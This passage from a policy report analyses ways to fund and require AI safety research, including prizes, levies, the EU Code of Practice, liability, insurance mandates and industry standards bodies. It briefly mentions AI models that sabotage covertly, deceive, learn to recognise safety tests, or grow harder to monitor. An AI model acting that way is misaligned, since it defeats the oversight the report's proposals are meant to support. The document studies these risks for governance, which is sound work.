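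The prize has to be much larger than the cost of an attempt. Suppose a method for detecting deception costs $10 million to try and has a 30 percent chance of working. One company with no other reason to try would need a prize of at least $33 million. If two companies try independently and split the prize when both succeed, each has the equivalent of a 25.5 percent chance of winning the full prize, which must then rise to about $39 million. The sponsor has a 51 percent chance of paying. On average it pays $20 million, the combined cost of the two attempts, but it pays nothing if both fail.

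The hard part of offering a prize is defining success. Anthropic could do so when it invited the public to attack its constitutional classifiers in February 2025, because success meant getting harmful answers through all eight levels of the test. Anthropic paid out $55,000. A prize for an honest model would be much harder to judge. Entrants could train a model to recognise a published test. If the sponsor kept the test secret, entrants would have to trust that it was fair, and a fault like the one xAI's staff found in MASK could lead the sponsor to pay the wrong team.

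A purchase commitment, which economists call an advance market commitment, rewards use as well as invention. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers would receive for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. Manufacturers earned the money only by supplying vaccines that met a set standard and countries wanted. A government could similarly promise to buy monitoring software for its own AI systems from any supplier whose product caught, say, 95 percent of hidden sabotage attempts with few false alarms.

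This would give suppliers a reason to make the software cheap and easy to install, which a prize for a research paper would not. The contract would still need a measurable target. A supplier could build software that caught the kinds of sabotage in the test but missed new ones, so the government would need fresh tests throughout the contract. Long-term research, such as work on supervising models that know more than people do, is poorly suited to this approach because nobody can yet specify the finished product.

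### A levy on every developer

A levy would collect money from all developers to fund research that all of them can use. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. A developer could no longer save money by leaving the research to others, because it would owe the levy either way.

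In the two-company example, a levy of 10 on A and 4 on B would pay for the best joint total of 14 units. A would be about 3.4 better off than when it did 10 units alone, because it would get 4 more units for the same money. B would be about 2.7 worse off, because it had been using A's research for free. The companies gain overall, but B has good reason to lobby against the levy and would probably drop out of a voluntary scheme. The size of the levy also matters, because A would offset one that paid for only 4 units, just as it offset the public fund.

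Each way of calculating the levy has drawbacks. A levy on revenue would take little from an open-weight developer that gives its models away. A levy on chips would be harder to avoid inside the country that imposed it, but it would also charge hospitals and universities that pose no frontier risk, and developers could rent chips abroad. A levy on the computing power used to train the largest models would charge the right companies, but it would make their safety experiments more expensive unless the law exempted them. An exemption would again raise the problem of deciding what counts as safety.

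The fund would also need researchers and access to models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an international AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and advanced models. They warned that it might struggle to get enough access to those models. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building them, which could leave a developer with fewer people able to use the project's findings.

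That loss could be serious for a developer with little absorptive capacity. Suppose a levy raises the safety research available to everyone from 100 units to 140. A developer that can absorb 60 percent of outside research gains 24 units, while one that can absorb 5 percent gains 2. Both may have paid the same amount. The levy has removed the financial advantage of contributing nothing, but the developer with no safety team is hardly safer and has fallen further behind the other.

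### Building competence or only paying

Of these designs, only a spending floor can directly force a lagging developer to hire people who understand safety research, and only if the developer must do the work itself. AI Futures Project would let companies donate the required computing power to outside nonprofits instead. That is sensible if the aim is more research, because the nonprofits may use the compute better. But a company like xAI could then comply without hiring any more safety researchers.

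Tax credits cover only part of the cost of safety research, so a company that sees little value in the research will seldom claim them. Prizes attract those who already have a good chance of winning. If a lagging developer has a 5 percent chance of success and a leader has a 30 percent chance, the lagging developer needs a prize six times as large to justify the same $10 million attempt. Public funding builds skill at universities, some of which reaches developers when they hire graduates. Purchase commitments can support software that works without specialists, which reduces the competence a lagging developer needs. Such software could be the quickest way to improve that developer's safety practice, provided someone at the company can still tell when it has failed.

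A levy could do more if developers could deduct the cost of applying shared research to their own models. A developer without a safety team would then have to choose between paying the full levy and spending part of that money on staff. The deduction should require a practical test as well as receipts, because a company can meet a spending target by relabelling work it already does. An auditor could ask the company to reproduce a published safety result on its own model and explain any differences, which would be hard without people who understand the research.

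## Legal duties, liability and insurance

A legal duty can make a developer change what it does, while a developer can pay a levy or turn down a subsidy and carry on as before. A rule may require a company to document its existing practice, copy a competitor's better practice, or go beyond anything its competitors have done. A careless company can document its practice with little effort, and copying brings it up to the level of the others. Only going further than competitors adds to the safety research that every developer can use.

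### The EU's state-of-the-art standard

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter was published on 10 July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Signing the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but it is not conclusive proof.

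The chapter depends heavily on two definitions. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines best practice as the methods that developers accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A company therefore cannot meet a state-of-the-art standard just by doing what its competitors do. If one laboratory publishes a clearly better test for deception, the other signatories may have to match it before it becomes common.

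The chapter does not apply this standard to everything.

| Task | Standard |
|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | State of the art |
| Testing a model and drawing out its full abilities | At least state of the art |
| Modelling and estimating risks | At least state of the art |
| Checking whether safeguards work | At least state-of-the-art techniques |
| Choosing safeguards against accidents and misuse | "Appropriate" |
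| Protecting a model from theft | "Appropriate", including a list of measures or equivalents |

A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary, and best practice can be enough. The chapter's introduction adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the introduction only guides how regulators and companies interpret the commitments, so the duty to copy the best tests is clearer than the duty to copy the best safeguards. A signatory could run an excellent test for biological-weapons risks and still argue that a filter less effective than Anthropic's is appropriate for its model.

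Even so, the testing rules could change what lagging developers do. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. xAI signed the chapter, so it must cover loss of control in its reports to the EU's AI Office, although its August 2026 model card left that risk out. Testers also need relevant qualifications, such as three years' work in the field or having designed a widely used test. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer without qualified staff must hire some or pay outsiders, so this part of the Code builds absorptive capacity more directly than a spending floor would.

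A standard that changes with research depends on the regulator keeping up with that research. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* warned, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition, that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years. Two years is a long time in this field. Meta, for example, was using Anthropic's Petri software within nine months of its release.

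### Copying, documenting and innovating under the Code

Leading developers already claimed to do much of what the Code describes. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. A written policy doesn't prove that a company follows it, but the result suggests that the leaders would need to do little new to follow the Code. The Code should mainly affect companies that had no such policies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

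Some of those companies may be able to comply on paper without learning much. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a safety framework template that any developer may copy for free. METR wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The template saves a small company legal work, but a developer could fill in the blanks without improving any safeguards. To find out whether a developer had done more than that, the AI Office would have to look at its tests. The office can ask for random samples of a model's answers, and signatories must keep a record of why they chose each method.

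The chapter's introduction says the Code should encourage companies to advance the state of the art. Its example is safeguards that block dangerous biology without blocking useful medical research, which it says take more effort than blunter methods. It also counts more efficient methods as advances if they work at least as well as existing ones. But none of the commitments requires a company to spend anything on discovering such methods. A signatory may use an innovative safeguard if it can justify doing so, or wait for someone else to publish one.

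The Code contributes to shared research mostly through its rules on access. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Competitors can read what these evaluators publish, but they learn less from the signatories' own reports. The AI Office receives the full reports, while signatories publish only summaries without commercially sensitive details, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

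AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. That is plausible for testing and outside access. The incentive to do research is indirect, because it arises when a company can't buy or borrow a good enough test for a new risk and has to develop one.

### Relying on a "similarly safe or safer" model

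A signatory can avoid some of these duties by showing that its new model is no more dangerous than an older one. It then does not have to use outside evaluators to test the new model, give them free access after release, or publish a summary of its report. The exemption applies separately to each risk.

The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. There must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

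The company then has to compare the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk. The company also must not know of any difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If it is uncertain, for example because it lacks information about the older model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

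These conditions make it hard for a company to rely on a competitor's safety conclusion. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models. It counts as knowing enough about another developer's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights but may not get the rest. The exemption will therefore mostly help developers releasing minor updates to their own products. It is much stricter than the marginal-risk clauses in company policies, because a dangerous model does not become a safe reference just because a competitor already sells it.

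One weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can qualify without ever having passed the full assessment. A larger weakness is in the Code's rules on theft, which do not require a signatory to protect a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker model than the one available free. But each stronger open release exempts more models, so the least cautious open-weight developer partly determines which models the others have to protect.

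### Who signed and what the EU has enforced

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its safety record, since Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index and Meta came fourth.

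The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a general-purpose model developer is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, which is large enough to matter to the company even if a low grade in a ranking does not.

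So far, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

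In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, according to the news outlet Rapporteur, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers urged the EU to go further, using its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories also wanted the EU to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

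These requests can improve documentation quickly. They will lead to copying only if the AI Office tells a company that its methods are below the state of the art and makes it adopt better ones. The first such decision will matter more than the definition of "state of the art", because developers will learn from it how far behind the leaders they are allowed to fall.

### American state laws

American states have relied mainly on transparency.

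| | Status | Main provisions | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | Documenting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state oversight office | Documenting |
| California's SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Private bodies certify developers, which gain protection in lawsuits | Copying, up to the certifier's standard |

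SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the best practices the industry agrees on, so a company that ignores a common practice has to do so publicly. The law also makes each company's own framework binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause.

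A law that holds developers to their own safety promises can discourage them from making ambitious ones. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for three months and another promises to test for "an appropriate period". If both stop after two months, the first may owe a penalty, but the second probably does not. Such a law would work better if regulators also set minimum requirements for what developers promise, as the EU Code does for testing.

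New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide which precautions were reasonable, and competitors' methods would have been obvious evidence. The final version closely follows California's law. Its maximum penalty is higher than California's, at $3 million for repeated violations, but that is still small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

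Under the original version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would have had a defence if sued over harm its model caused. This would give a lagging developer a reason to copy the certified practice, but it would give the leader little reason to improve on it, because a company that barely passed would get the same legal protection as one that did much more. If certifiers competed for customers, they might do so by being lenient. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* questions whether bills like SB 813 are needed, because insurance for product quality is already developing without such a law.

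What Illinois's SB 315 adds to these laws also depends on whether it requires developers to do more than describe and follow their own plans.

### Standards set by the best performer

Under Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, the government sets energy-efficiency targets several years ahead for products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. It bases each target on the most efficient product in the category and allows for likely technical progress. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it sells. Enforcement relies mostly on advice and the threat of bad publicity, with small fines as a last resort.

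The results were good by the government's own measure. Refrigerators improved by about 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, against an expected 30 percent, and air conditioners by 68 percent between 1997 and 2004, against an expected 66 percent. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, and beating a target so easily may mean it was too low.

Suppose such a rule applies to AI companies A, B and C, which score 60, 50 and 20 on a safety test. The regulator sets the next standard at 60, and each extra point costs $1 million.

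| | Score now | Cost to reach 60 | Cost if A first raises the standard to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | $10 million |
| B | 50 | $10 million | $20 million |
| C | 20 | $40 million | $50 million |

A standard of 60 helps A because its competitors have to spend $50 million between them to meet it, while A spends nothing. B and C may have to raise their prices or delay their next models. If the regulator had used the average score of about 43 instead, B would have had nothing to do and C would have needed only 23 more points.

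The rule also makes further progress less risky for A. Without it, A would spend $10 million to reach 70 while B and C spent nothing, which would put A at a disadvantage if customers didn't care about safety. With it, B and C each eventually have to spend $10 million more as well, so A's improvement no longer puts it behind. However, A can't return to 60 later, and once B and C have caught up, A can no longer attract customers by being safer.

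A has more reason to hold back if the regulator adds a margin for expected progress, because improving now raises the target it must meet later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose the standard is 10 percent above the best current score, and each point costs $1 million up to 70 and $3 million above that. If A stays at 60, its target is 66, which costs $6 million to reach. If it improves to 70 first, its target becomes 77. It then spends $10 million on the first improvement and $21 million on the second, which is $25 million more than if it had stayed at 60. B's and C's bills rise by the same amount, so A's relative position doesn't change, but A would still rather avoid the expense if customers won't pay for the extra safety.

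A regulator could weaken this effect by announcing targets several years in advance, or by waiting longer before making the leader's improvement mandatory. Both would let the leader keep more of the reward, but the other developers would stay below the best known standard for longer, which is dangerous where a single careless developer can cause great harm.

The rule would encourage progress more than sharing. If A published the method behind its score and this halved the cost of each point, its competitors would together pay $25 million instead of $50 million to reach 60. A would do better to publish its score and keep the method secret. A best-performer standard for AI should therefore also reward publication, for example by giving a later deadline to a company whose method others can use.

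An AI model's resistance to misuse is harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use. A model can learn to recognise a public safety test, so regulators would need new tests for each round. A score based only on resistance to misuse could also reward a model that refuses everything, so the target would have to combine resistance to harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones. Top Runner's average across products wouldn't suit misuse either, because an attacker can choose whichever of a company's models is easiest to misuse.

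The EU's state-of-the-art standard has some of the same advantages and problems. A leader's published test can raise the requirements for its competitors and, next time, for the leader too. Because the standard isn't a numerical score, companies have more room to argue that they already meet it.

### Negligence and the custom of an industry

Under negligence law, a company must generally pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. A court decides after the harm has occurred which precautions were reasonable, so no regulator has to specify them in advance.

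The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison of costs in a 1947 case. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *PL*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the probability but not eliminate it, *P* is the reduction. Courts rarely do this calculation with actual figures, but it includes much of what they weigh.

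Hand ruled in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that a company can be liable even if it did what the rest of its industry did. Two tugs were towing coal barges along the American east coast in 1928 when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather warnings that would have led them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway because radios were cheap and available, and a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. The case concerned whether the tugs were fit for sea, but American lawyers cite it widely on negligence.

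Custom still counts as evidence of what is reasonable. In medicine, American courts have traditionally let custom define the standard, so a doctor who followed accepted practice usually had a good defence. Nobody knows yet how closely courts will follow *The T.J. Hooper* in cases against AI developers. If they follow it closely, a developer could be negligent for omitting a filter even if most of its competitors omitted one too.

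### How a leader's paper raises the care expected of others

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a filter would prevent it. The filter would then avoid an expected $100 million in losses a year. If nobody has built such a filter, developing and running it might cost $300 million in the first year, so leaving it out is not negligent under Hand's test. If a competitor then publishes a working design that costs $60 million to copy and run, leaving the filter out becomes negligent, even though no legislature has acted and the risk of an accident is the same.

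A published method also makes a victim's case easier to prove, because the paper shows that the precaution existed, how well it worked and how much of a burden it imposed. Anthropic's first paper on its constitutional classifiers showed all three, and a later version that is cheaper to run reduced that burden (*B*) for every developer. A company that omits such filters can still argue that its model is less dangerous or that the results would not apply to it, but it would have trouble claiming that no suitable precaution was available.

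A developer's published safety research puts legal pressure on competitors that ignore it. They can't escape this pressure by refusing to read the papers, because courts ask what a reasonable company should have known as well as what the defendant did know. They would do better to keep enough safety staff to follow the research. The EU Code may have the same effect outside Europe, since a victim's lawyer could cite its testing requirements as evidence of what a careful developer does.

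The same rule can discourage publishing. Suppose the leader publishes a filter but installs it only on its most capable model, because running it on cheaper models costs too much. If a cheaper model then causes an accident, the paper becomes evidence that the leader knew how to prevent the accident. A paper that exposes a weakness is even riskier to publish, a concern Delaney and colleagues raised about model organisms of misalignment. Publishing can also benefit the leader by raising its competitors' legal duties, but that benefit depends on someone suing them successfully and is less immediate than the leader's own legal risk.

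American federal courts generally don't let a victim prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements a company made after the injury, partly so that companies will not be afraid to make repairs. Legislators could protect published safety research in the same way. However, a broad protection would take useful evidence from victims, and a company might publish its internal warnings just to keep them out of court. A narrower rule could stop victims from using a paper to prove that its publisher was negligent, but let them use the facts in it against other developers. It would not need to protect the publisher's internal messages or its decision to ignore a known danger.

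Liability has other limits that better research cannot remove. Victims must show that a particular model caused their harm, which is difficult when an attacker used several. Court cases can last longer than a model stays on the market. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of very large losses gives it less reason to be careful than it should. In 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* found that a sudden liability of $20 billion could well bankrupt some start-ups but not the largest technology companies. The leading start-ups have since become far more valuable, so this limit matters less for losses of that size, but it still applies to a catastrophe that costs trillions.

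### Insurance as shared research funding

Insurance can make companies less careful, because a company that doesn't pay for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to offset it by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss, and charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that these measures can sometimes make a company more careful than it would have been without insurance. Its author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI but did not fund the paper.

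The paper's main concern is that developers are racing for market share, so rare catastrophes seem less urgent to them than falling behind. It puts less weight on whether they could pay for accidents, and supposes that Sam Altman or Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if his company had to hold $20 billion in cash. An insurer is not in the race and doesn't have to choose between safety research and a better chatbot, so it may pay for precautions that its customers would postpone.

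The paper proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine accidents. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover them all. It could be a mutual, which its policyholders own, or a joint association of insurance companies. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the only company it covers, because the developer would in effect be insuring itself.

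Such an insurer would have a reason to fund research that no single developer would fund. In the earlier two-company example, A does 10 units of research and B does none. If one insurer takes on all the losses that the research would reduce, an extra unit is worth 14/*R* to the insurer, the sum of its value to the two companies, so the insurer pays for 14 units. It recovers the cost through premiums, and B can no longer use the research without contributing. The mandate would in effect make the developers join a shared research programme.

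The US nuclear industry is a partial precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant owners realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and spreads good practice. A company must belong to the institute to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspection results affect its premium. According to the paper, this system has raised safety across the industry.

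The nuclear case also shows that insurance alone is not enough. Before Three Mile Island, plant owners already had liability insurance from a pool of ordinary insurers. The paper takes the later success as a sign that mutuals may handle shared risks better. But the mutual mainly insures owners against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns, which they have strong reasons to prevent. Many of the worst AI accidents would mainly harm outsiders. Federal regulators, who can close a plant, were also essential to the system, so it is hard to say how much the mutual contributed.

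### When an insurance mandate would fail

How much research the insurer funds depends on how much of the loss it covers. Suppose it covers only half of A's and B's losses in the example. A unit of research is then worth 7/*R* to the insurer, so it pays for 7 units. A still bears half its own losses, but once 7 units are available, another is worth only about 0.7 to A and costs 1, so A does none. The total falls from 10 units without insurance to 7 with it. Under these assumptions, the insurer must cover more than about 71 percent of the losses for the total to exceed 10. A low coverage limit could therefore produce less shared research than no mandate. A mutual might avoid this because its members also care about their uninsured losses, but only if they agree to fund research to reduce those losses.

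Competing insurers would recreate the original problem. If one covered A and another covered B, A's insurer would pay for 10 units and B's would use the results. Insurers might also underprice the risk to win customers, or accept a completed checklist instead of a real inspection, as critics say has happened in other industries. The paper therefore proposes one insurer or a very concentrated market. But a developer that a monopoly insurer refused to cover might have to close, and the members of a mutual insurer could use that power against a new competitor.

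The law also has to make developers liable for the losses, because an insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm for which nobody can successfully sue its customers. The paper favours making developers liable without proof of negligence, or making one party alone liable, so that the insurer knows which risks it covers. Developers and insurers must also expect to pay. They have less incentive to prevent a disaster if they believe that the government would rescue a company as important as OpenAI afterwards.

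Insurers would also struggle to set premiums, because no AI catastrophe has yet provided data on losses. They would need good models of the risk and enough technical staff to judge each developer. This could help safety research, since insurers would have to pay for better tests. But they might also base premiums largely on guesses, or on how impressive a developer's documents look. A careless developer that paid the same premium as Anthropic would have little reason to change.

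According to the paper, a well-designed insurer would probably fund research on controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities and perhaps interpretability. It would probably not fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' current products, so public grants would still have to pay for much of this exploratory work.

A mutual insurer might withhold its safety research from non-members, since its members would be paying for it. That would stop outsiders from free-riding but leave them with worse safeguards. Members would have good reason to share at least the methods that prevent catastrophes, because an accident at an uninsured foreign developer could damage the industry's reputation and lead governments to restrict every developer.

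## Joint research and industry standards bodies

Developers could also share the cost of safety research, or agree on common standards, through a body they run themselves. Joint research adds to what members know about safety, while standards mostly affect whether they apply that knowledge. AI companies have so far put more effort into standards than into joint research.

### What a joint body changes for its members

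In the earlier two-company example, Company B had good reason to drop out of a voluntary levy because it could use Company A's research for free. Companies would have the same reason not to fund a joint body whose research anyone could use.

Restricting the results to members changes B's choice. As a member, B pays for 4 of the body's 14 units and gains 6.6. If it stayed out, it would have to do its own 4 units and gain only 1.5, so it joins. But a company that stays out anyway, perhaps because its managers see no danger, has 4 units of protection instead of the 10 that A would have published. The public bears part of that loss, and A may too if an accident at B leads governments to restrict the whole industry. The body would do better to reserve for members something harmless to withhold, such as a certificate that business customers ask for.

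Penalties matter more for safety practice, because a company can sign up to a standard and then ignore it. It has a financial reason to comply only if

*c* < *qF*

Here *c* is the yearly cost of complying, *q* is the chance that the body catches a member that doesn't comply, and *F* is the penalty. If complying costs $50 million and the body catches one violator in four, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If inspections catch four in five, the threshold falls to $62.5 million. Expulsion is the harshest penalty most voluntary bodies can impose, so *F* is whatever membership is worth. If membership is worth $20 million in reputation, the threat of expulsion won't make anyone comply at that cost.

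A body that doesn't check its members' practices may also attract careless companies. They get the same credential as careful companies without paying for the precautions, and they probably need it more.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At its founding, the Forum opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to making them safe. The six did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Staff from the member companies work together on reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous biological abilities. The Forum does not inspect or grade its members.

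In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three types of information: flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The best reason to keep a new jailbreak secret is that publishing it would help attackers, and the agreement lets a member warn the others without publishing it. A developer outside the Forum may have the same flaw and hear nothing about it. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders also can't tell how much the members share.

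The agreement covers warnings, so it does little to pool research. The Forum's AI Safety Fund comes closer. The members and several philanthropists set it up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million for independent researchers, and it has called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. Unless donors have added to it, its grants over three years cannot have come to much more than $10 million. OpenAI alone promised three-quarters of that amount to the UK's Alignment Project in a single gift. The fund can support some useful projects, but it is too small to change how much research any member does itself.

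### A standards authority modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money so that the organisation could afford skilled staff and enough computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks had begun before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

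Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed the order, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. They went ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

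The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, had too few resources for the job. None of the authority's planned functions is safety research, although common testing rules would increase demand for good tests.

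李 reports that the authority would probably leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations. It could include them later if their models reached a capability level it would define. It would therefore start with the three companies that account for 90 percent of the safety publications in the Future of Life Institute's count, and leave out most of the developers with the weakest records. That does little about misuse, where the weakest safeguards matter most. However, three companies can agree on a standard faster than nine, and others could adopt it afterwards.

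The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes from the law, which generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Membership in the AI authority would be voluntary, and no public agency would oversee it. Stan notes that its founders have not set out any enforcement powers. In terms of the inequality above, the founders have described how the authority might raise *q*, the chance of catching a careless member, but have not said what *F* would be.

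The authority's independence would depend partly on its staff. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human feedback who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. 李 cautions that nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. METR evaluates OpenAI's models under contract, so an authority that accredited auditors would need rules about its advisers' conflicts of interest.

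There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026. The companies' target extended into 2027, so the lack of news doesn't mean they had abandoned the plan.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes more companies but commits them to less. Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review sets out the four layers of control described in the accord's 308-word text. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee review the results and make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

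The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what an auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds something serious, so a company could comply fully and still release a model that its own auditor considered dangerous.

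The White House announced deadlines later, after meeting the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, it said the companies had agreed that by the end of the month they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they planned to introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards in place, and each would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Deadlines make it easier to notice a company that has done nothing, though a company that misses one faces only some embarrassment. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

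The accord adds little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to embed outside evaluators. It could change more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. An internal team that only checks controls would not produce research, but its members would have to understand other developers' methods well enough to judge their own company's, which would begin to build absorptive capacity. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law over time. If Congress passed such a law, the companies' voluntary work would become the draft of a binding rule. That prospect gives them a reason to do the work properly, but also to keep its requirements easy to meet.

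### What antitrust law allows

Competing companies need to be careful about what they agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal without looking at their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. In the economic model of jointly chosen research, competitors that learn little from each other profit by agreeing to do less research, which gives some support for treating such agreements with suspicion.

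Joint safety research is fairly secure under US antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act covers theoretical work, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. Two developers could probably use it to run an interpretability programme together or build a shared set of tests for deception.

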